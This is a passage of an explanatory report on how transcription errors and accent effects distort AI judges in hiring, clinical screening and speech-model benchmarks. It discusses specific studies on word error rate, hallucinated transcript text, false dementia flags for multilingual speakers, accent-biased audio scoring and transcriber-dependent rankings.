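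This is an allegation, and it concerns a different system from HireVue's. But a script checker is much more exposed to transcription errors than the interview models were. If it scores the share of scripted words that appear in the transcript, someone who reads the script perfectly gets only 50% when the recogniser gets half the words wrong. A longer call would not make the score more accurate on average.

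The agencies investigate first and can then attempt a settlement or issue a letter that allows the employee to sue, according to *AI screening systems face fresh scrutiny*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Public Justice's case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, listed no outcome in November 2025, and none appears to have become public by early December 2026. Federal law prevents the EEOC from publishing charges, so the lack of news doesn't show whether the investigation is still open.

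## Health screening from recorded speech

Some health services now use software to phone patients after an operation, estimate a person's anxiety from a short recording or look for early signs of dementia in spoken answers. Most of these systems work at least partly from an ASR transcript, and a wrong result can lead to a missed complication or a needless referral. Developers still judge the recognisers mainly by WER, which is a poor guide to these harms.

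### Which errors change a clinician's understanding

The most direct evidence comes from *WER is Unaware*, in which clinicians rated transcription errors. The recordings were 21 follow-up calls after cataract surgery, made by an automated agent from the company Ufonia, and 21 mock general practice consultations. Two eye doctors read a careful transcript and a commercial speech recogniser's version of 298 patient utterances, along with the few turns before each one. They rated whether the recogniser's version would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant.

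In one example from their instructions, "not painful, just a bit gritty" becomes "painful" in the transcript, which counts as a significant impact. In another, the transcript wrongly suggests that a social smoker also vapes, which counts as a minimal impact. The two doctors gave the same rating 79% of the time. Most of their disagreements were between no impact and minimal impact, and they settled all of them by discussion.

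WER correlated weakly with these ratings. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.21 between WER and clinical impact. The average WER of utterances with a significant impact was only 15 percentage points higher than that of utterances with no impact. The best of the 28 measures tested, a small language model that checks whether two sentences imply each other, had a correlation of only 0.42.

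WER would probably correlate better with harm on complete calls. The researchers left out every utterance that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly and deliberately added some with many errors, so the average WER in the sample was about 50%. Perfect transcripts have a WER of zero and do no harm, so including them would have raised the correlation. The result still shows that, among sentences with errors, WER is a poor measure of how much those errors matter.

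The researchers, several of whom work for Ufonia, then built a judge to imitate the doctors. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro both versions of each conversation and used 248 of the rated examples to refine its instructions automatically, penalising it most for calling a significant error harmless. On the remaining 50 examples, it matched the agreed ratings 90% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 96%. The doctors' first ratings matched 94% and 80% of the time, but this comparison favours the doctors because they settled the agreed ratings themselves.

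This judge could help a clinic choose between speech recognisers. It can't protect a patient during a call, when there is no careful transcript to compare with the recogniser's output. It also predicts whether a doctor would misunderstand the patient, and the errors that mislead a doctor may not be the ones that change another model's score.

### Anxiety and depression scores

*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* measured how scores changed with the transcript used. During the COVID-19 lockdown in Scotland, 111 people recorded themselves at home talking about their daily lives for one to two minutes. The same day, they completed a standard questionnaire that scores anxiety and depression separately, each from 0 to 21. Three language models then estimated both scores from a human transcript and from transcripts produced by three versions of Whisper, whose WERs ranged from 8.6%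 to 10.1%.

These are the correlations between the models' estimates and the questionnaire scores, using the human transcripts and those from Whisper Small, the least accurate version:

| Model | Anxiety, human transcript | Anxiety, Whisper Small | Depression, human transcript | Depression, Whisper Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.469 | 0.503 | 0.564 | 0.511 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.379 |
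| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.451 | 0.338 | 0.475 | 0.422 |

Phi-4 seems to have estimated anxiety better from a worse transcript. The researchers suggest that it had been giving too much weight to "erm", which Whisper often deletes. The prompt had encouraged this by telling the models to look for hesitation markers, including "erm". Half the speakers were 62 or older, and hesitations in older people's speech may have little to do with anxiety.

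That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. "Erm" was also prominent among the words the other two models gave as reasons for their anxiety scores, yet their correlations fell. Phi-4's correlation fell to 0.430 with the large version of Whisper, which also tends to delete hesitations. Phi-4's improvement could also easily be due to chance. Gemma's drop for depression is the only one of the six changes in the table that is statistically significant by a standard test for correlations measured on the same people.

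Transcription errors also made Llama less consistent. Each model scored every transcript three times. Agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.75 with human transcripts to 0.36 with Whisper Small's for Llama's anxiety scores, while Phi-4 and Gemma stayed at about 0.9 or higher throughout. The researchers conclude that choosing a good language model matters more than choosing a more accurate recogniser. That holds for the three recognisers they compared, but all were versions of Whisper with nearly the same WER.

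The study doesn't report results by speaker group, and its averages could hide a large problem in a small group. Suppose 11 of the 111 people had an accent that the recogniser handled badly, and the errors lowered their anxiety scores by 3 points each while everyone else's stayed the same. The average change would be 0.3 points, and 90% of the scores would be within a point of the score from the human transcript. Both figures would be better than those of any of the three models. But a person in the affected group who should have scored 10, which this questionnaire counts as borderline, would get a normal score of 7.

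Deleting a word can also make scores more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. If Whisper removes "erm", a judge may stop mistaking an older person's habitual hesitations for anxiety, but it may miss the anxiety of someone who hesitates because they are nervous. The overall correlation could stay the same while the errors moved from one group to the other.

Speech recognisers' accuracy differs between groups of speakers in clinical recordings. In *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025) tested eight recognisers on interviews at a psychiatric and neurological hospital in India and found systematic gaps in accuracy by gender and between patients and clinicians. They also cite a German clinical study in which error rates were higher for speakers born outside Germany.

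### Similar word error rates, different false alarms

Groups can also have similar WERs but very different results. Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, tested CognoMemory, a British screening tool they had helped develop. A virtual agent gives each person 14 tasks, including verbal fluency tests, picture descriptions, a reading task and questions such as what has been in the news recently. Classifiers then label the person as healthy or as having mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

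Pahar and colleagues trained the classifiers mainly on 974 people who spoke only English, 206 of whom had dementia or mild cognitive impairment. They then tested them on healthy people only, so every label of impairment was a false alarm. These are the results for the most accurate classifiers, which were language models trained on ASR transcripts:

| Group | Healthy people tested | Average age | People with a human transcript | Wrongly labelled as impaired |
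|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, younger | 163 | 48 | 11 | 12% |
| English only, older | 56 | 83 | 22 | 16% |
| Also speak Somali | 54 | 41 | 50 | 37% |
| Also speak Chinese | 47 | 56 | 37 | 28% |
| Also speak a South Asian language, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 8 | 31% |
| Also speak a South Asian language, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 6 | 35% |

(The tool's developers counted Arabic among the languages of the two South Asian groups.)

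Overall, the classifiers wrongly flagged 33.2% of the healthy multilingual speakers and 13.2% of the healthy people who spoke only English. In real screening, people wrongly flagged would face needless worry and perhaps further tests. The mistakes were also more serious for some groups. The classifiers labelled 25% of the South Asian group in Sheffield as having dementia, compared with 4% of the younger English-only group. Age can't explain the difference, since the multilingual groups were much younger than the older English-only group.

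The transcripts came from NVIDIA's NeMo recogniser, whose WER was 39% for healthy English-only speakers and between 37% and 43% for the multilingual groups. Pahar and colleagues found no significant difference in WER between English-only and multilingual speakers, and concluded that transcription quality alone doesn't explain the false alarms. But the two South Asian groups had only 14 human transcripts between them, so the test could have missed a real difference there. Whisper had a WER of 60% for Somali speakers and 39% for healthy English-only speakers. That gap is too large to dismiss, but it didn't cause these false alarms because the classifiers used NeMo's transcripts.

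The recogniser may have lost different kinds of words for different groups, even though their word error rates were similar. Pahar and colleagues could test this by running the same classifiers on the human transcripts, which they have for 87 of the 101 Somali and Chinese speakers. If the false alarms remained, the recogniser would not be the main cause.

The classifiers that used transcripts were significantly less accurate for multilingual speakers than for English-only speakers, particularly on memory, fluency and reading questions. A classifier that used only measurements of the sound was less accurate overall, but its accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

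One possible cause is place names. In answers about recent news and schooldays, the most distinctive words of people with dementia included place names, while healthy people also named politicians such as prime ministers. The South Asian speakers often mentioned where they or their families came from, such as Pakistan or Lahore. A classifier may therefore have learned to treat place names as a sign of dementia. Pahar and colleagues didn't test this, but they could by replacing every place name with a neutral word and rerunning the classifiers.

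Place names can't easily explain the gap on the reading task, because the speakers didn't choose the words. Differences in those transcripts must come from how people read or how the recogniser transcribed them, so transcription errors may have contributed. On the fluency tests, some people may have thought of fewer words because they were speaking an additional language. A classifier trained almost entirely on English-only speakers could misclassify that as cognitive decline.

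The bias may be worse in practice. For each test, Pahar and colleagues added four-fifths of the group in question to the training data, all of them healthy. The classifiers could therefore learn that Somali speakers' answers, for example, were normal, but they still wrongly flagged 37% of the Somali speakers. A clinic using the tool on a new community wouldn't have training data from that community.

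The study also can't show how often the tool misses dementia in multilingual speakers, because all the multilingual people with cognitive impairment whom the researchers approached didn't know enough English to complete the test. Raising the threshold for multilingual speakers would reduce false alarms, but these data can't show how many real cases the tool would then miss.

Removing the transcript may not solve the problem either. Pahar and colleagues trained classifiers on DementiaBank, a public collection of picture descriptions, and even the one that used only sound was significantly less accurate for multilingual speakers.

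### Text that nobody said

A recogniser can also add words the patient never said. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language impairment after brain damage. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the recording. Of those, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations between people. Invented text was more common for speakers with long pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

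At a rate of 1% per clip, 13% of patients would have invented text in at least one of their 14 CognoMemory answers if the errors were independent. But the errors would probably be concentrated among people who pause a lot, so fewer patients would be affected, though some would have several such answers.

Sentences invented in transcription can look like clinical evidence. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found them in 4 of 16 conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added a sentence that ended "My wife, whom I loved so much." A judge screening for depression would have no reason to discount it. In a test for aphasia or dementia, an invented sentence could also make a patient seem more fluent than they are.

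Whisper invents text because it learned to predict likely next words, and it tends to do so even when there is little or no speech to transcribe. Later versions still do this, though somewhat less often. Zolkepli tested 1,168 clips of background noise and other non-voice sounds and found that Whisper-large-v2 wrote words for 98.8% of them, large-v3 for 89.9% and the faster large-v3-turbo for 80.7%. The clips aren't recordings of patients, so the figures don't measure how often Whisper invents text during a screening.

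Developers can train a recogniser to output nothing when there is no speech, but it may then delete real speech. The Malaysian company Mesolitica trained a version of large-v3-turbo that wrote words for only 9.3% of the same clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the original. It also output nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech, which would be a serious fault for speakers with aphasia, whose repetitions a clinician may need to see.

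Zolkepli got better results by training Whisper on recordings without speech and on synthetic speech containing the phrases it tends to invent. The best version recovered 82.7% of real phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original large-v3, but it still produced text for 47.8% of a set of difficult real recordings with no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted large-v3's internal activations. This cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 86.9% to 27.3% but slightly increased errors on real speech.

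CrisperWhisper, the Whisper variant designed to keep hesitations, provides some direct evidence on aphasia. Its developers tested it on the AphasiaBank recordings that had caused trouble in the 2024 study. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that the model invented no harmful text but got stuck repeating itself on ten recordings. The developers could remove those loops automatically because the repeated words had impossibly short durations.

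Newer recognisers can still make many errors on impaired speech in other ways. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested them on speech from people with dysarthria, which affects control of the muscles used in speaking. On the most severely affected speech, the WER was 53% for Whisper, 60% for GPT-4o and 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a 2025 test on aphasia cited by *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026), the best of four recognisers had a median WER of about 21%, and all four transcribed too few verbs. A judge that assesses grammar could mistake the missing verbs for a symptom.

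An operator will have trouble finding invented text by reading transcripts. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, found that text-based detectors became less accurate without a reference transcript, which a clinic won't have for a new patient. Detectors that used the recogniser's internal states worked better and needed no reference, but a clinic using a commercial service may not have access to those states.

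### What counts as a correct transcript

All these error rates depend on treating a human transcript as correct. Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, argue that several transcripts of the same speech can be correct. A verbatim transcript keeps every "um", repeated word and false start, while a clean transcript removes them to make the text easier to read. For a person with aphasia, a clean transcript therefore omits hesitations that can help clinicians diagnose the type of aphasia and follow the patient's recovery.

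Professional transcribers made verbatim, clean and legal transcripts of nine hours of AphasiaBank recordings. In the legal transcripts, they kept hesitation markers and qualifications such as "I think" but tidied up some speech errors. The speakers were 29 people without aphasia, 18 with fluent aphasia and 12 with non-fluent aphasia, in which speech is slow and halting. Choi and colleagues scored the same recogniser output against each kind of transcript.

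The company Rev AI offers a recogniser with a verbatim mode and a clean mode. This is how much higher its WER was, in percentage points, for people with non-fluent aphasia than for people without aphasia:

| Recogniser's mode | Scored against verbatim transcripts | Scored against clean transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 13.5 | 21.7 |
| Clean | 19.8 | 10.7 |

The mode that matches the reference transcript looks fairer. When the recogniser correctly outputs an "um" in verbatim mode, scoring against a clean reference counts it as an inserted word. People with aphasia hesitate more, so this adds more to their WER. But the gap is still more than 10 points in every case, so the choice of reference explains only part of it. The groups were also small, and Choi and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between the gaps could be due to chance.

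Choi and colleagues propose a measure of the harm done by requiring one kind of transcript. For each group, it is the WER against the required reference minus the lowest WER against any of the three. With the recogniser in verbatim mode and clean references required, this is 30.44 − 17.53 = 12.91 points for people with non-fluent aphasia and 8.76 − 4.03 = 4.73 points for people without aphasia. They call the difference an epistemic injustice, meaning that it wrongs people as speakers whose words deserve to count. Several of the researchers have worked for Rev AI, which sells both verbatim and clean transcripts.

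The measure can understate harm in health screening. When Rev AI's clean mode is scored against clean references, the measured harm is zero for every group, because that is the most favourable pairing. But both transcripts omit hesitations, so a clinician or judge who needs them is worse off than with the verbatim mode, which has higher measured harm.

Choi and colleagues also recommend that developers report the range of WERs across all accepted kinds of transcript. This makes sense for a general-purpose recogniser, whose customers have different needs. For a particular judge, the task usually determines which reference transcript is right. If hesitations affect the score, for example, the reference has to include them.

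The same choice can hide the effect of transcription errors. In the anxiety study, the human transcripts included "erm", so the researchers could see what happened when Whisper left it out. If the transcribers had also removed every "erm", the judge would have received nearly the same text from both, and the test would have shown little effect from the deletions.

Even a measure based on clinical impact has to fit the condition. The judge in *WER is Unaware* is instructed to treat missing filler words as harmless, which is reasonable for a call about a patient's eye after surgery. But it would also score as harmless the removal of every "um" from an interview with someone who has aphasia, where those hesitations can be relevant to the assessment.

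## Judges that listen to the audio directly

An audio judge is a single model that receives the recording and the scoring instructions and returns a score. Because it doesn't use a transcript, it can't inherit a recogniser's errors, such as deleted hesitations or the wrong drug name. It can also, in principle, use pauses, tone and emphasis. The Korean experiment gave some reason for optimism, since the model that took speech as input beat the chain at every noise level.

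A recording carries the speaker's accent, along with clues to gender and age that people can't easily mask. A transcript removes most of this information. Switching to an audio judge could therefore replace one kind of error that differs between groups of speakers with another.

### The same scripts in five accents

*The Cost of Sounding Different*, a University of Washington study from October 2026, tested this with identical scripts spoken in five accents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-Audio 1.5 and Qwen 3 Omni scored the readings on a scale from one to seven. The researchers first used synthetic voices and then recordings of 52 people. Some accents received lower scores for content as well as delivery.

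Researchers can keep the pace and sound quality of synthetic voices nearly the same, so little besides the accent can explain a gap in scores. But a synthetic accent may be a poor imitation of a real one. Recordings of real speakers avoid that problem, but the speakers also differ in their microphones and in how well they read aloud.

Fifty-two people is also a fairly small sample for five accents, about ten speakers each if they were spread evenly. If the average scores of speakers with the same accent had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two accents would have a margin of error of about 0.45 points either way, so the sample could confirm a large gap but couldn't measure a small one precisely.

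The same models also transcribed the recordings accurately. An audio judge could give an accent a low score because it misrecognized the words, much as a text judge can give a low score because of transcription errors. Or it could recognize the words correctly and still rate them lower. Accurate transcription makes the first explanation unlikely, so the bias probably arose in the judging.

This is not quite proof, because a model may process a recording differently when transcribing it than when scoring it. A more direct check is to give each model the transcript it wrote and ask for a content score. Accurate transcripts of the same script are nearly identical whatever the speaker's accent, so their scores should be too, apart from variation between runs. If the gap disappears when the model scores text instead of audio, the sound must have caused it.

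The lower content scores are the most important result, because differences in sound can't justify them when the arguments, examples and grammar are identical. The lower delivery scores could be justified, since the recordings do sound different and some speakers may have been less clear. People make the same mistake when their impression of one quality influences their ratings of others, which psychologists call the halo effect. The models may have learned it from human writing or ratings, but their scores can't show where it came from.

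The content gap also means that an employer can't remove the disadvantage by dropping the delivery score. Suppose an audio judge scores a group 0.6 points lower on delivery and 0.2 points lower on content, although its answers are just as good as other groups'. If the overall score is the average of the two, the group loses 0.4 points. Dropping the delivery score reduces the loss to 0.2 points but doesn't eliminate it.

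### Whether delivery should count

Some evaluators have good reason to score delivery. A test of spoken English has to assess whether listeners can follow the candidate, and a broadcaster hiring a newsreader will care about pace and emphasis. But "delivery" is vague enough that a judge can take it to include how close the speaker's accent is to a mainstream one, even though people with strong accents can be easy to understand.

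An operator should therefore name the qualities that matter for the job or test, such as audible volume, a suitable pace and intelligibility, and leave out general impressions such as "polish". If a model can transcribe every word a person said, it has little basis for a low intelligibility score. The speech might still take listeners some effort to understand, which a transcript doesn't measure.

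Human ratings are an imperfect check on delivery scores because listeners give accented speech lower ratings too. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), 320 people rated synthetic speech under several sets of instructions. They rated foreign-accented speech as less natural, and changing the instructions reduced the difference but did not remove it.

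The researchers also tested UTMOS, software that predicts listeners' naturalness ratings, on recordings of Japanese people speaking English. Less proficient speakers tended to get lower scores, even though every recording was of a real person and so natural by definition. As with interview ratings, close agreement between an audio judge and human listeners could simply mean that both give lower scores to the same accents. Better instructions for the raters would help, but the experiment with 320 people suggests they wouldn't be enough.

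### Scoring speakers and answering them

Other studies from 2026 found accent effects of very different sizes. Many of them tested assistants rather than judges, and giving a speaker worse advice is a different fault from giving them a lower score.

*VIBE* (2026) covers both kinds of behaviour to some extent. It gave audio models recordings of real people and compared their open-ended responses across accents on five tasks. Its measure is a normalised form of total variation distance, which for two groups is

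distance = ½ × the sum, over all possible responses, of |share in group A − share in group B|

Suppose a model recommends a technical course to 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and a language course to everyone else. The two groups' recommendation rates differ by 0.1 for each course, so the distance before normalisation is 0.1.

In a check on L2-ARCTIC, a collection of English sentences read by 24 non-native speakers, the average distance was 8.25 for Advisory, the task with the most accent bias, and 1.97 for Candidate Review, the task with the least. Candidate Review is the closest of the five tasks to an interview judge's work, so its low distance is evidence against a large accent effect in scoring. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all the speakers were non-native, so the check would miss a penalty that fell equally on every non-native accent. The distance also measures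 only how much the responses differ, not which group they favour, so it can't be converted into points on a judge's scale.

*VIBE* shows that the choice of model matters. The model DeSTA had the most accent bias on four of the five tasks. The ranking of the models was also similar on the study's main collection, in which everyone reads the same paragraph (rank correlation 0.76). Testing several audio models on one set of accents should therefore give an operator a fair guide to which will be most biased on another set.

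*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested only how audio models answer. Three of them gave advice to speakers with different accents, and a language model rated the advice. With LFM2-Audio, the average helpfulness rating was 0.59 points higher for southern British speakers than for Eastern European speakers, but with Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the accents with the highest and lowest average ratings was only 0.14 points.

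The result also depended on how the researchers asked for the ratings. When the rating model compared two answers at a time, the answers given to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of the comparisons and lost to those for every other accent. When it picked the best and worst answers from a larger set, the researchers found no significant difference between accents. Comparing answers in pairs can turn a small but consistent difference in quality into a lopsided win rate, because a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. The effect on advice was therefore probably real for some models but fairly small. The models were also about equally polite to everyone, and 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness ended in a tie.

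These results can't replace a test of scoring. The small gap in helpfulness for Qwen 3 Omni, one of the judges in the University of Washington study, gives little idea of how it would score the same speakers. To give good advice, a model mainly has to work out what the person said, but to give a score it also has to rate the person's performance, which leaves more room for the accent to influence the result.

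*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) is further evidence that accent often matters less than other factors. It put spoken multiple-choice questions to nine audio models in Chinese, English and Korean, varying the accent, the speaker's gender and the order of the options. The models' answers were most sensitive to the language and the order of the options. But multiple-choice questions have correct answers, which limit how much an accent can change the response. Accent could have more effect on a score from one to seven for "content", which has no correct answer.

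Audio judges are also sensitive to order. If a judge tends to prefer the first of two recordings, an operator who always puts the native speaker first will find an accent bias that isn't there. Running every comparison in both orders avoids this. Smaller models also tended to give slightly less consistent answers than larger ones in the same family, so an operator who switches to a smaller one should repeat the test.

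Video can also introduce bias. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both sound and images. When they paired a native speaker's recording with an Asian face, most of the closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, reported a non-native accent. This task is closer to scoring than the advice experiments are, because the model has to describe the speaker. A judge of video interviews that made the same mistake could mark people down for an accent they don't have. The simplest protection is to give the judge only the sound when its instructions concern only speech.

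### Whether the recording makes a judge more accurate

An audio judge receives more information than a judge with a transcript, but this helps only if the model uses it well. *MTalk-Bench*, a test of spoken conversation with AI systems, found that models judged annotated transcripts more reliably than raw audio. An annotated transcript includes notes on what a listener would notice, such as a laugh, an angry tone or a long pause. Annotations can therefore give a judge much of what a plain transcript loses.

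Having people write the notes is slow and expensive for a system that scores thousands of interviews. Software could write them, but a tool that labels some accents "hesitant" or "unclear" too often would put the accent bias back into the text. The judge couldn't check the labels because it doesn't receive the audio.

A January 2026 study likewise found that a judge with only the transcript did at least as well as an audio judge. This is plausible for tasks where the words determine the quality of the response, but it shouldn't be extended to tests of pronunciation or fluency.

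Audio judges may produce these results because they rely too much on the text supplied with a recording. A July 2026 audit found that they followed the labels and formats they were given. If a file is labeled "confident speaker" and the judge gives it a high score for confidence, the score may match a human's, but it is weak evidence that the judge used the sound. An operator can test this by attaching the opposite label to the same recording. If the score changes substantially, the judge is relying on the label.

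This also weakens the case for a compromise in which the judge gets both the recording and an ASR transcript. The model is meant to use the sound to correct the transcript, but if it tends to rely on the text, it may keep the recogniser's errors. The recording also still exposes the speaker's accent.

### Choosing between the two designs

A judge that listens to the recording avoids the recogniser's errors but hears the speaker's accent, which a transcript hides. Transcripts still contain other clues about the speaker, such as dialect grammar and place names, and the language models in *Invisible Filters* gave lower scores to Indian job seekers than to British ones from transcripts alone.

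An operator can compare the two designs using one model that accepts both text and sound. The model scores the content of each answer three times, from the ASR transcript, from the recording and from the reference transcript. Subtracting the last score from the first gives the transcription effect. Subtracting it from the second gives a matching figure for sound, here called the audio effect:

audio effect = score on the recording − score on the reference transcript

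For content, both effects should be close to zero in every group. This doesn't require identical scripts, because each person's answer is compared with itself, so an operator can use real interviews. It doesn't work for delivery, which the reference transcript leaves out. These invented averages on a seven-point scale show how the results might look:

| Speakers | Transcription effect | Audio effect |
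|---|---|---|
| Mainstream accent | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Regional accent that the recogniser handles fairly well | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Deaf speakers, with half their words transcribed wrongly | −1.5 | −0.8 |

The speakers with a regional accent score 0.1 points below the mainstream group when the judge reads the transcript and 0.4 points below when it listens to the recording. For the deaf speakers, the gap is larger with the transcript (1.4 points) than with the recording (0.8 points). The operator can't pick the fairer design without knowing who will be scored. Both gaps for the deaf speakers in this example are so large that a person should score their answers.

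When both content and delivery matter, the operator can score content from the transcript and delivery from the recording. The accent then can't lower the content score directly, although transcription errors still can. The two scores have to come from separate requests to the model, because a judge that gives both scores in one request has the recording while it scores the content. That arrangement produced different content scores for identical scripts.

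## Rankings of speech AI that depend on a transcriber

Companies also use chained evaluators to rank voice models. Group-dependent error can favour one family of models over another, just as it can favour one accent over another among human speakers.

Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes a common method. Big Bench Audio contains 1,000 spoken reasoning questions, such as whether an argument is valid or how many pieces of fruit someone has. The voice model answers aloud, Whisper transcribes the answer, and a language model marks the transcript correct or incorrect against the official answer. The judge's instructions are to accept misspelt names and numbers written as words. This allows for harmless differences, but a model that correctly says "invalid" can still be marked wrong if Whisper transcribes the word as "valid".

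Artificial Analysis replaced the judge in March 2026 and again in May. Under its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the speech model still answers aloud and a language model still compares the answer with the official one, but the company no longer names the transcriber. Unanswered questions now count as wrong, so the speech model would presumably lose the mark if the transcriber dropped its answer entirely.

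Suppose a voice model gives the right answer to a share p of the questions, transcription errors turn a share a of its right answers into wrong ones, and they turn a share b of its wrong answers into right ones. Then

score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a and b are both 0.5%, a model with p = 50% still scores 50%, because the errors cancel. A model with p = 99% scores 98.5%, because it has almost no wrong answers that could be marked right by mistake. Transcription errors therefore lower the best models' scores the most, and those scores are now very close together. In mid-November 2026, the top five scores on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* were 99.7%, 99.2%, 98.9%, 98.8% and 98.7%, with five answers separating second place from fifth.

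Gaps that small could be due to chance even with perfect transcripts. StepAudio 3 Realtime, which had the top score, lost only three marks in total, so transcription errors can't account for more than about three. But another model's voice might be harder to transcribe. Big Bench Audio makes up a quarter of the company's overall index, where first and second place were 0.2 points apart, equivalent to eight Big Bench Audio answers.

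Transcription probably had little to do with the large gaps in the first results. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 92% with written questions and answers, while its speech version scored 66%. Artificial Analysis tested a chain that converted GPT-4o's written answers into speech. Whisper transcribed those answers too, yet the chain lost very little accuracy.

Some tests score a model without transcribing its speech. On τ-Voice, a customer-service test that also counts towards the index, a model passes most tasks if the customer's records end up in the right state. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores the text that a voice model produces alongside its speech. Because the text and speech can differ, *TELEVAL* also compares the text with an ASR transcript of the speech, but the recogniser's errors can affect that comparison.

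### One recogniser picks, another grades

Text-to-speech software sometimes garbles or skips a word. Developers can reduce these errors with best-of-N selection, which means generating N recordings of a sentence, transcribing each with a speech recogniser and keeping the one whose transcript is closest to the text. A second recogniser then grades the chosen recordings, again by comparing transcripts with the text.

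Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, found that the result depends on how the two recognisers are related. They generated three recordings for each of 1,127 test samples with the speech generator F5-TTS. The recognisers that picked the best recording were wav2vec 2.0 and two sizes of Distil-Whisper, a compressed version of Whisper. Larger recognisers from three families then graded the choices. These are the WERs, in percent:

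| Recording used | Graded by Whisper | Graded by wav2vec 2.0 | Graded by HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first one, with no selection | 2.06 | 1.52 | 1.92 |
| Picked by wav2vec 2.0 | 1.99 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| Picked by small Distil-Whisper | 2.04 | 1.50 | 1.77 |
| Picked by large Distil-Whisper | 1.88 | 1.45 | 1.74 |

Large Distil-Whisper appears to be the best selector when Whisper is used for grading, and wav2vec 2.0 appears best when a larger wav2vec 2.0 is used. The two selectors tie when HuBERT is used. Yu and Kang calculated the lowest WER that a perfect selector could have reached with the same recordings. With Whisper grading, Large Distil-Whisper achieved 26.0% of the possible improvement, compared with 7.9% for wav2vec 2.0. With the larger wav2vec 2.0 grading, Large Distil-Whisper achieved 18.2% and wav2vec 2.0 achieved 26.1%.

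A simple model shows how this can happen. Whether a recogniser transcribes a recording correctly depends partly on how clear the speech is and partly on the recogniser's quirks. A selector therefore favours recordings that are clear or suit its quirks, and a grader with the same quirks gives both kinds higher scores. Suppose clarity has variance Q, each recogniser's quirks have variance E, the selector's and grader's quirks have a correlation of ρ, and everything is normally distributed. The real improvement in clarity is proportional to Q, but the improvement that the grader measures is proportional to Q + ρE. If Q and E are equal, the measured improvement equals the real one when ρ = 0 and is 1.5 times as large when ρ = 0.5.

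When wav2vec 2.0 was used to choose from five recordings, the chosen recordings had a WER of 2.20% measured with Whisper, which is worse than no selection. Measured with the other two transcribers, the same recordings had WERs of 1.41% and 1.75%, clearly better than no selection. A developer who used only Whisper would have concluded that the selection did not help.

The evidence is stronger for Whisper than for wav2vec 2.0. With Whisper grading, large Distil-Whisper led by 0.11 points with three recordings and 0.26 with ten. With wav2vec 2.0 grading, it trailed by only 0.04 points in both cases, or about nine words out of 22,540 if the samples averaged 20 words. Yu and Kang compared each selector with no selection but didn't test whether the selectors differed significantly.

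### Why similar networks can disagree

An obvious explanation is that related recognisers process sound in similar ways. Yu and Kang tested this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same recordings, from near 0 (little in common) to 1 (essentially the same). They then calculated how well pairs of graders agreed on the WERs that resulted from 13 ways of selecting recordings.

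Transcribers with similar internal representations didn't always produce similar rankings. Small Distil-Whisper and Whisper-medium had a representational similarity (CKA) of 0.978, but their WERs had a correlation of −0.52, so selections with a low WER under one tended to have a high WER under the other. The large wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models had a CKA of only 0.55, but their WERs had a correlation of +0.94.

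Yu and Kang suggest that the result depends on whether the selector and the grader are the same model or close relatives, much as language models can favour their own writing when used as judges. Small Distil-Whisper was both a selector and a grader, so it graded some of its own choices. Whisper-medium never did, which could explain why the two disagreed. Shared family also seems too broad an explanation. In the main test, small Distil-Whisper achieved none of the possible improvement when graded by Whisper, but 22.6% when graded by HuBERT. Large Distil-Whisper, which did benefit from Whisper's grading, is a compressed version of Whisper's large model, so direct descent may matter more than belonging to the same family.

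The test of CKA used only six pairs of graders, and only one pair came from the same family. The correlation between CKA and agreement was −0.36 across all six pairs, but +0.32 without the same-family pair. By a standard approximation, a correlation of −0.36 from six points has a 95% interval of about −0.91 to 0.64, so these data can't establish a general relationship in either direction. They do show that a high CKA isn't enough to make two graders agree.

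### Combining recognisers from different families

As a remedy, Yu and Kang propose having wav2vec 2.0 and large Distil-Whisper each rank all the recordings, then combining the ranks. One version picks the recording with the best average rank. The other, stricter version picks the recording whose worse rank is best, so a high rank from one recogniser can't make up for a low rank from the other. If one recording is ranked first and third and another is ranked second by both, their averages are equal, but the stricter version picks the latter.

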